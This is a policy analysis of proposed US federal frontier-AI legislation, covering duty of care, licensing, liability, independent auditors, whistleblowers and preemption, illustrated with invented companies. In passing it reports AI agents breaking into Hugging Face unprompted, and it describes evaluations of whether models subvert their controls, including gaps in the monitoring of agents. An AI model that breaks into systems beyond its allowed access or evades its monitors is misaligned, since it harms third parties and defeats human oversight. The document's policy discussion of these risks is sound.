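Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also favors government tests. In September she argued that scientists at the national laboratories should test whether the most powerful models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help someone develop biological or nuclear weapons. On October 7 she released a broader plan to address catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. If the plan follows her September position, a laboratory's findings about a model's safety would matter more than the developer's own.

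### A duty of care

The most closely watched talks were among Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar. They have published no text, so what is known comes from aides and lobbyists. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported on September 11 that developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. Three days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) added that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

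In the negligence case *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. By this test, Condor AI, the largest of the invented companies, would be negligent if it left out the classifier, which prevents expected losses of 50 times its cost. Even without the classifier, its model would pass the FRONTIER Act's comparison of total benefits and risks.

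A developer's own protocol would be evidence under such a duty, and it could help either side. If Tern released a model that exceeded its own 0.5% limit for dangerous requests, the government could use Tern's framework against it. If the model met the limit, a judge could still decide that 0.5% was too high. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's cases, tugboats without working radios lost their barges in a storm. The court held the tugs' owners liable even though few tugs carried radios, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

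This avoids a weakness of the state acts, which give companies a reason to promise little. A developer could not escape the duty by writing a vague framework, because the duty would apply even if it had written nothing. But a company might not learn what the duty required until after a dispute, and judges have no settled practice for frontier AI to compare it with. Senators would also have to decide whether a blocked model stays available during a court challenge. Keeping it offline could cost the company months of sales if the order was mistaken, but leaving it available would mean the order had no effect while the danger was greatest.

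On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that without bipartisan agreement, any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session after the election, and added, "I'm frustrated by that." No bill from the three senators had appeared by early December.

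### Government standards and licenses

The most demanding federal design with support from both parties is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, proposed by Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. They released an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

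*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes how much further the draft goes. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company used it internally or released it. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A developer's framework would therefore be compulsory, but following it would not be enough. Tern could meet its own 0.5% limit and still fail if the government's limit was 0.1%.

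The draft would also let CAISI require a developer to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' abilities grow, or on the resources used to build them. Resource limits would be easier to enforce because inspectors can count chips, while there is no agreed unit for measuring ability. CAISI could require meaningful human oversight as well, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

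A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how well AI systems develop other AI systems, which would provide some of the missing measurements. Rep. George Whitesides's office describes the bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help build the tools to control the pace of such research.

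Apart from the emergency powers, most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If the president signed it in July 2027, most of its duties would start in January 2029. CAISI would need much of that time to hire evaluators for every covered company. But Anthropic and OpenAI would probably release several generations of models before then. Congress could shorten the wait for duties that need few government staff, such as incident reports.

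Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would do the evaluations. A developer's protocol would probably form part of its case for approval, much as a medical device maker's test plan does at the FDA.

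Other proposals focus on stopping a dangerous model. A bipartisan House "kill switch" bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a company that defied an emergency shutdown order could owe $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's figure. If Condor defied an order for 45 days, it could owe $900 million, or 4.5% of its annual revenue.

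Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would restrict the government's power to block a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, a list that omits chemical weapons. Anthropic called the proposals "sensible policies".

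In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. The June directive supports the second point, since the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline without publicly showing anything close to this level of danger. But the department's legal authority was doubtful, and its broad power might not survive in court. The bill would replace it with a narrow power that probably would.

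Some bills would require only disclosure. In March, Jacobs and Beyer joined the Republican Mike Lawler in introducing the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would require companies to disclose how they build, train and deploy their models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency*, 2026). The FTC would enforce a separate Senate measure on disclosure (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026). Such laws can expose a weak protocol, but they don't require the company to improve it.

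### Liability for harm

Liability laws let developers choose their safeguards but make them pay if those safeguards fail. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with the Democrat Dick Durbin in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over the harm they cause, according to Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm. On the day Cantwell released her plan, a House Democrat proposed a draft bill to make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could have used such a rule to claim compensation from OpenAI.

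In an ordinary product case, a company can point to its testing as evidence that it was careful, and the injured person can cite warnings the company ignored. Under strict liability, a company can owe damages however careful it was, so its protocol would help only by preventing harm. Liability also covers smaller-scale harms that the catastrophic-risk bills leave out, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to attempt suicide.

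Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose Condor has $100 billion in assets and its model has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. A safeguard that halves the risk is worth $5 billion to society, but it saves Condor only $500 million in expected payments, because Condor can pay at most $100 billion. If the safeguard costs $1 billion, Condor has no financial reason to buy it. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but no insurer is likely to cover the full $1 trillion.

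### The coalition letter

On September 16, while the Senate talks were still active, 20 organizations and five individuals sent Thune and Minority Leader Chuck Schumer a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signers included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Institute for Family Studies and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. They asked above all that the law "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. They also wanted mandatory independent evaluations and wanted states to be free to add their own rules.

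The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting the first demand. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require tests without setting a standard, and a duty of care would leave judges to set much of the standard. Hashim and colleagues write that the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The coalition's two-page letter understandably proposes no particular limits, but this leaves the hardest work, setting them, to whichever agency is put in charge.

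### The case against new duties

The simplest case for no new statute is that existing authorities already give the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, a view Trump stated on September 14. Hacking and fraud are crimes whether or not someone uses AI to commit them, California is suing OpenAI under general laws, and the Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market within hours.

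Opponents of new duties can add several more arguments:

- **Cost and incumbents.** Suppose compliance costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 75% of Wren's average annual revenue but 0.025% of Condor's. The Cato Institute, in an analysis of the draft Great American AI Act, warns that licensing even the auditors could lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over its own regulator.
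- **Rules frozen too early.** Tern's biology test was obsolete after one generation of models. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, changing the definition of an advanced AI system would take a new act of Congress.
- **Political misuse.** Cato also worries that officials could use unfounded safety claims to block models from companies they dislike. A licensing agency would have that opportunity with every release.
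- **Speech.** In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption software. Requiring permission to publish model weights might therefore resemble requiring permission to publish a book.
- **China.** If American developers were six months ahead, a 45-day wait before every release would use up a quarter of that lead in the products people can actually use. Chinese developers publish their weights, and no American law can recall those copies.

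These arguments are strongest against licensing. An agency that must approve every model needs tests that don't yet exist for some of the most serious risks, and each month of delay does some harm even when the model turns out to be safe. The arguments are much weaker against incident reporting or whistleblower protections, which delay nothing and don't require predicting what the next model can do.

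Supporters of a new statute can also answer the individual arguments against it. Congress can exempt small companies, though the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does not, and can let an agency update its tests. The *Junger* court said that a judgment about regulating code should consider what the code does as well as what it expresses, and model weights convey very little to a human reader. A government review can overlap with the weeks a developer already spends on its own tests. Thune himself told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without harming the country's position in the AI race.

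Events in the summer of 2026 are the best evidence against relying on existing law. Criminal law did not stop OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, and prosecutors would struggle to show criminal intent because nobody had told the agents to do it. Existing export law did let the government stop Fable 5, but through a secret order of the kind Cato fears. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argues more broadly that Congress failed the public when it let social media companies regulate themselves.

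Some of the best-known skeptics don't oppose every statute. In 2025 Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let companies seek temporary waivers from federal rules that hold back their AI products. A year later he was negotiating safety legislation, although he described its aim narrowly as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Cato criticized the June directive as unpredictable and wrote that "light-touch regulation can have pro-innovation effects" if it replaces such improvised decisions. It even worried that most of the Great American AI Act's governance rules would expire after three years, leaving companies unsure what came next. Cruz and Cato therefore accept a federal role, though a narrower one than the coalition wants, and the argument for no new statute at all comes mainly from the White House.

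### What happens in January

Like the FRONTIER Act, these bills lapse on January 3, 2027 unless they become law first. Schiff and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published their proposals only a month before that date, so the proposals are realistically drafts for the next Congress. The SAFE AI Act starts with a Republican sponsor, Maloy, while the revised FRONTIER Act had none when it appeared. Obernolte, who led the July version of the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, was still talking to her but had not formally joined the new bill.

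Democrats retake Congress in January, according to Hashim and colleagues. The majority party in each chamber chooses the committee chairs, so Cruz would lose the chair of Senate Commerce, where Cantwell is the top Democrat, and Brian Babin would lose the chair of House Science. Energy and Commerce, where the FRONTIER Act is pending, would also get a Democratic chair. Committee assignments aren't final until the new Congress votes on them.

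Democratic chairs could schedule hearings and committee votes that Republican leaders put off, but most bills would still need 60 votes to advance in the Senate. Trump could also veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. A federal statute before 2029 will therefore probably need a good deal of Republican support or a president who no longer thinks existing law is enough.

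## Who should check that developers follow their protocols?

Checking a safety protocol can mean finding out whether the company followed it (a compliance audit) or judging whether the protocol is good enough (an adequacy assessment). Tern Labs, for example, promised that no more than 0.5% of dangerous requests would get through its safeguards. An auditor could confirm fairly quickly that Tern ran the test and that 7 of 2,000 requests (0.35%) got through, so Tern complied. It is much harder to decide whether 0.5% is low enough, or whether the 2,000 requests resemble what a determined attacker would try.

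A company can pass every compliance audit if it promises very little. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped design the model of independent verification organizations (IVOs), therefore wants more than compliance audits. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Hadfield calls verification "an independent crash test of the products themselves". But a good protocol is useless if nobody follows it, so a law needs both kinds of check. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly compliance audit of large developers and, for the largest, also an adequacy assessment by an IVO.

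### Four possible checkers

| Checker | Who chooses and pays it | What it can see | What it is best placed to judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own audit team | The company | Almost everything, every day | Compliance | Its members work for the people they check |
| A private auditor | Usually the company | Whatever the contract or the law allows | Compliance | It wants the company to hire it again |
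| A licensed IVO | The company, from a list of licensed firms | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Adequacy | No licensed firm exists yet |
| A government laboratory such as CAISI | The government | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Adequacy, especially where the evidence is classified | It has little money, and developers can refuse |

An internal team is the only one of the four that is present when something goes wrong during routine work. For example, an internal audit before the Hugging Face break-in could have found that OpenAI's staff had no clear way to reach someone who could stop the tests. But an internal team can't reassure the public by itself, because its managers decide what it investigates and publishes.

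A government laboratory has no such conflict of interest, though it may come under political pressure. When testing is voluntary, developers can also refuse it access. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The two had worked together before. CAISI also depends on developers' consent, and it is small. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) put its appropriation at $15 million, while the Associated Press put it at $10 million.

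Congress could give CAISI more money and make its tests compulsory. Hadfield prefers licensed private firms, arguing that the necessary tests don't exist yet and that a market for verification would attract the investment and talent to invent them. That is plausible, but firms in a market provide what their customers want. If the customers are developers, they may want a quick and painless assessment more than a better science of measurement.

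### How the FRONTIER Act would license assessors

Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a firm that wanted to become an IVO would submit a plan to the under secretary of commerce for AI security. The plan would set out:

- the benchmarks and methods the firm would use to judge a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards
- how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer took it
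- how it would keep its methods up to date as models changed
- its subcontractors, and the technical qualifications of everyone doing the work

Before granting a license, the under secretary would have to find that the firm had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. The rules would require firms to report their funding sources and audit their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The under secretary would also have to find every element of the firm's plan "adequate to ensure" that the models it assessed reached an acceptable level of risk mitigation. No honest applicant could meet that standard if it were read literally, because an assessor can recommend a safeguard but can't make the developer install it. "Adequate to determine whether" would be more realistic.

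The under secretary would have to revoke the license of a firm that submitted a misleading plan, seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. A firm would also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to carry out. This rule gives firms a strong reason to report weaknesses in writing, though a nervous firm might bury the serious problems among dozens of trivial ones.

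The bill would give an IVO timely access to unredacted materials, staff and systems. The developer could impose only narrow confidentiality rules, and the IVO would have to describe in its report any material limit on what it saw. Compliance auditors would also get broad access, but under tighter conditions. A developer could require them to read documents on its premises and restrict their note-taking.

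An IVO would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the under secretary and the developer at the same time so that the developer couldn't soften them first. If Condor AI received a report on March 1, it would have until March 15 to describe its fixes. The IVO would then have a week to give a signed opinion on whether they are adequate. By March 31, Condor would have to send that opinion to the under secretary and publish a redacted copy of the report. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the IVO would have seven days to submit a supplemental report.

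If an IVO concludes that a catastrophic risk is imminent, the bill requires it to refer the matter to the commerce secretary "as soon as practicable" and within 72 hours, which is a long time if a model has already escaped. The secretary could then issue an emergency order.

The bill would protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury caused by an IVO's willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms would enter the market, since none could pay for a billion-dollar disaster. But under immunity this broad, losing its license would be almost the only penalty an IVO faced for careless work. Congress could instead cap an assessor's liability at several times its fee, which would give assessors some financial reason to be careful.

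The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would report to Congress every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity, barriers to entry and any threats to their independence. The first report would be due a year after enactment, about six months after the deadline for the licensing rules, so it might cover very few firms.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the Illinois act, the developer picks and pays its own auditor. Bullock expects a race to the bottom, in which auditors compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The act's standards are too vague to prevent this. They call for "generally accepted" auditing practices in a field that has hardly any, and Illinois gave no agency explicit power to write better standards. Bullock considers the provision itself well designed and blames the problem on the state's limited capacity to regulate distant technology companies.

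The FRONTIER Act has part of the same problem. It would bar developers from making a compliance auditor's pay depend on the results, and licensing would keep out the worst assessors. But a very large developer would still "retain" its own IVO, and nothing in the section on IVOs would stop it from switching to a more lenient one when the contract ended.

Congress could take that choice away by having the government assign evaluators. Rep. Lori Trahan's updated bill is an early opportunity to do so.

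#### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this choice comes from a 2013 study of factories in India, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. The state of Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid these auditors, as AI developers will in Illinois.

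The economists worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly selected 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements, a step called a back-check.
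- In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust) in the air, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, a sign that auditors were making up convenient numbers. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit.

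Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average compared with the others, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a change of that size would move a typical plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. This modest improvement came from changing how auditors worked, without stricter limits on pollution.

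#### How far the result carries over to AI

The conflict of interest is the same in both industries, so the experiment is a strong reason not to let developers choose and pay their own auditors. The experiment does not show which change matters most, because the plants received all of them together. A law that copied only the random assignment might achieve much less.

AI also lacks some of the conditions in Gujarat. An engineer can repeat a smokestack reading with a standard instrument, whereas two experts may disagree about how to measure loss of control. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors, while the FRONTIER Act's top tier may contain only about five companies. Assigning evaluators to them at random could send a biological weapons specialist to assess computer security. Choosing at random from the firms qualified for each job would work better, and would also prevent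 officials from picking a friendly or hostile evaluator for political reasons.

Most important, when an honest reading showed that a plant had broken the limits, Gujarat's regulator could punish the plant, even by closing it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no penalty for leaving a weakness unfixed, so honest assessors might produce better reports under that law without making the models much safer.

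Back-checks would transfer well, at least for tests that a computer can repeat. Suppose five developers each receive two IVO reports a year, each based on 50 tests. If CAISI repeated 10 tests at random from each report, it would run 100 tests a year, far fewer than if it assessed every model itself. If an IVO had misreported 5 of the 50 tests in a report, CAISI would have a 69% chance of repeating at least one of them. Over two such reports, the chance would be 90%. A small laboratory could therefore keep much larger private firms fairly honest if developers had to give it the same access as the IVOs.

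### The evaluators who exist

A national system would start with very few evaluators. Hadfield says small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, do the strongest independent work. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with those three and Goodfire for its first "embedded" assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company. Apollo's team has six people. If each of five very large developers needed a team that size all year, the country would need 30 full-time evaluators for embedded assessments alone. The same few people are also attractive hires for the developers.

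Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, some leading AI evaluators refuse payment from developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists at least 15 assessments since March 2023. METR accepted no compensation for any of them, though companies provided free access and computing. Three involved Chinese models and no cooperation from the developer. Nonprofits that don't charge for their work depend on donors, so they can't easily grow to meet the demand a legal requirement would create. They also depend on developers for access, which a company can withhold from an evaluator it finds inconvenient. A legal right of access would end that dependence, but central payment would not.

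#### What developers let them see

Outside testers have gained better access to models since 2025. They could use early versions of GPT-5 and a version without the usual refusals, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). In June 2026, METR could also read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's public post (METR, 2026).

Outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A pre-release test would also miss weaknesses in the company's own controls, such as monitors that don't cover every internal use of a model.

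In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's November agreements but concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* support that view. Transluce takes no fee for its six-week pilot, which starts in early December, but OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although those models may pose risks long before release.

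Transluce won some useful protections. It can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right for Apollo to explain the limits of its work. Apollo's four-month pilot is meant to examine whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors during training, testing and internal use.

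Within three weeks, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, said this mischaracterized the initial access and that discussions were continuing. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right about the original agreement, but when the evaluator and the developer disagree about access in a voluntary pilot, the developer decides. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer that refused an IVO reasonable access could owe $1 million a day.

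#### What the 2026 audits found

METR and Redwood Research's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in was one of the few outside audits to examine a company's procedures as well as its models. *Un audit de trois semaines sur site chez OpenAI* (Le Fil IA, 2026) reports that the same two organizations later spent three weeks at OpenAI and found serious gaps in its monitoring of AI agents, but that OpenAI redacted much of their report. Such a finding is valuable because a company's own list of safeguards would probably not reveal which activity the safeguards miss.

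Developers have also wanted control over what evaluators publish. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarizes a Reuters report on negotiations over that control. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information. Some redactions are reasonable, but the July text of the FRONTIER Act handles disputes over them better than a private contract does. If a federal or state official thought a redaction in an IVO's report was too broad, the under secretary would have 30 days to compare the redacted report with the original and decide whether the law allowed the redaction.

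Even with full access, evaluators may lack good methods. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is less of a problem for compliance audits, because checking, for example, whether a company revoked an employee's access to model weights requires no new science. Congress could therefore start compliance audits soon and phase in adequacy assessments as methods improve and the number of evaluators grows.

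### Whistleblowers

Employees can see things that an assessor who reports twice a year will miss, but they may lose their jobs for reporting them. Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report a violation of the law.

The state acts allow Tern to loosen its limit for dangerous requests so that it could release a model that had failed its test. If Tern did so, an engineer who feared that the model would help people make pathogens would probably have no violation to report.

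Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover this case. According to Bullock, it would protect employees of AI companies who tell an appropriate government agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has done nothing illegal. The engineer would need to describe a particular danger, for example by citing the failed tests and the kind of help the model gives. A general fear that AI is advancing too fast would not be enough.

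Bullock calls Grassley's bill the gold standard and criticizes the June draft of the Great American AI Act for protecting only reports that someone has violated federal law. State laws, including California's, already protect such reports, so the draft would have added little. Trahan's office signaled it might fix this in a later version.

Employees who are protected from retaliation also need an agency that will investigate their warnings. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require the under secretary to review every incident report from a developer, but would make reviewing reports from members of the public optional. A warning from Tern's engineer could therefore go unread. Congress could require the under secretary to read every report from a developer's current or former employees, and to order an outside assessment when one describes a credible and serious danger.

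## Should national rules replace state laws?

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so Congress can displace state laws on a subject. Lawyers call this preemption. Proposals for AI have used three forms of it:

- A broad bar stops states from regulating a whole activity, whether or not federal rules take the place of theirs. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 did this to state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services", as the legal research institute LawAI notes.
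- A matched bar displaces state rules only on the subjects that the federal law itself covers.
- A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states demand more. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, gives the Clean Air Act as a model.

In July 2025, the Senate struck a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that limit or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It included no federal safety rules to replace those laws. The Senate removed it even after the proposed pause was cut from ten years to five.

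### The executive order of December 2025

Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. He also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from certain federal broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

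An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. It could argue that a law like California's SB 53 interferes with interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The ruling left in place a California ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. Even if the task force won a case against one state's law, other states' laws would remain in force. Companies can sue without the task force, as xAI did that same month over California's training data law.

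On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress its legislative recommendation, which asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". States kept legislating. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act a week later. Connecticut's governor then signed a broad AI law despite a veto request from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, and Illinois enacted its law in July. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that displacing state AI laws will take a bipartisan compromise, and nothing since has suggested otherwise.

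### Four state laws under three federal versions

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan attempted that compromise with the Great American AI Act in June 2026, then narrowed its preemption in the FRONTIER Act in July. In November, Trahan proposed a floor. Four state laws show how much the wording matters:

| State law | June: three-year bar on regulating model development | July: bar on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | November: federal floor |
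|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, on catastrophic risk | Falls | Mostly falls | Survives where it is more protective |
| California's AB 2013, on disclosing training data | Falls | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, which includes protections for minors | Probably survives | Survives | Survives |
| Colorado's SB 189, on automated decisions such as hiring | Mostly survives, but some duties on developers may fall | Survives | Survives |

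#### The June draft

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would have barred any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development meant what a developer does before release, including training, fine-tuning, testing and deciding whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The draft would have exempted general laws, common-law claims and laws on activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model.

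The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) said the draft would "federalize" SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts by replacing them with similar federal duties. It said the draft would preempt AB 2013 and part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated content. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the bill itself made no such distinction, and all of these laws would have lost their force. Large frontier developers would still have had to publish a safety framework, but voluntary NIST standards would have replaced the watermarking duty. Small developers would no longer have had to disclose anything about their training data. Trahan's office defended this last change by arguing that AB 2013 burdens startups and open-source developers because it has no size threshold.

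#### The July bill

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas it regulates, and this ban would have no expiry date. The Act expressly preserves laws protecting minors, so Idaho's rules for children would remain in force. Colorado's law doesn't concern catastrophic risk. AB 2013 would probably survive too, because the Act covers disclosures about training only when they relate to catastrophic risk. These changes won Public Knowledge's support, according to Capitol Releases.

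SB 53 would keep its whistleblower protections, which are outside the three areas. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the clause is aimed at SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, but California could make two arguments from the wording for keeping more of its law. First, "new" could mean only duties that a state creates after the federal law passes. Second, the bill defines transparency as disclosing information, which covers publishing a framework but perhaps not following it. Congress could avoid years of litigation by listing the sections of state law it means to displace.

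The July wording may displace too much state law in its clause on incident reporting, which covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without limiting these to catastrophes or frontier models. The clause could therefore override a state law that required developers to report patients harmed by a medical chatbot. The advocacy group ARI warned that drafting problems might lead the bill to block laws protecting patients and consumers. Limiting the clause to catastrophic risk, as the bill does for transparency and audits, would fix this.

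#### The November floor

Broadband Breakfast reported that Trahan's November summary replaced the bar with "floor preemption", which would let more protective state laws stand. The outline of the SAFE AI Act, published the same day, also set a floor.

If federal law set only a minimum standard, some parts of SB 53 would survive and others would not. Its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is weaker than the July bill's 72-hour deadline, so the federal deadline would presumably replace it. But SB 53 requires a framework from a frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue even if that company has spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years. The July bill would not, so California's rule would be more protective in that case. The full text of the revised bill will need to specify whether courts should compare state and federal law clause by clause or as a whole. A state rule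 could still be overridden if it conflicted directly with federal law, for example by ordering a developer to publish something that federal law required it to keep secret.

### How courts might read "specifically regulating"

Any bill that lets states regulate the use of AI but leaves regulation of its development to the federal government will need a boundary between the two. The June draft produced the most detailed argument about where courts would draw that boundary.

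Bullock notes that no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating". The phrase is narrower than "relating to", which would catch any state law with a connection to the subject, but broader than "expressly regulates", the wording of the federal law on commercial email, under which courts look only at a state law's text. Bullock expects courts to ask what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012).

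In that case, federal law stopped states from adding their own rules for how slaughterhouses operate. California banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, and argued that it was regulating sales. The Court held that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Otherwise a state could impose any rule it liked on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in some other way. By the same reasoning, a state that couldn't tell developers how to train a model couldn't ban the release of models trained differently. (The meat law's preemption clause was broader than the June draft's, as Bullock acknowledges.)

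Bullock thought that, on this reading, the June draft would almost certainly preempt Colorado's law. It might also preempt Idaho's chatbot law, because companies might be able to comply only by changing how they train their models. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply on Substack, argues that Bullock overlooked the word "model". The draft covered the training of models, whereas most state laws regulate the products that companies build with them. A chatbot company can follow Idaho's law by adding filters, age settings and a procedure for users who mention suicide, and many such companies don't train models.

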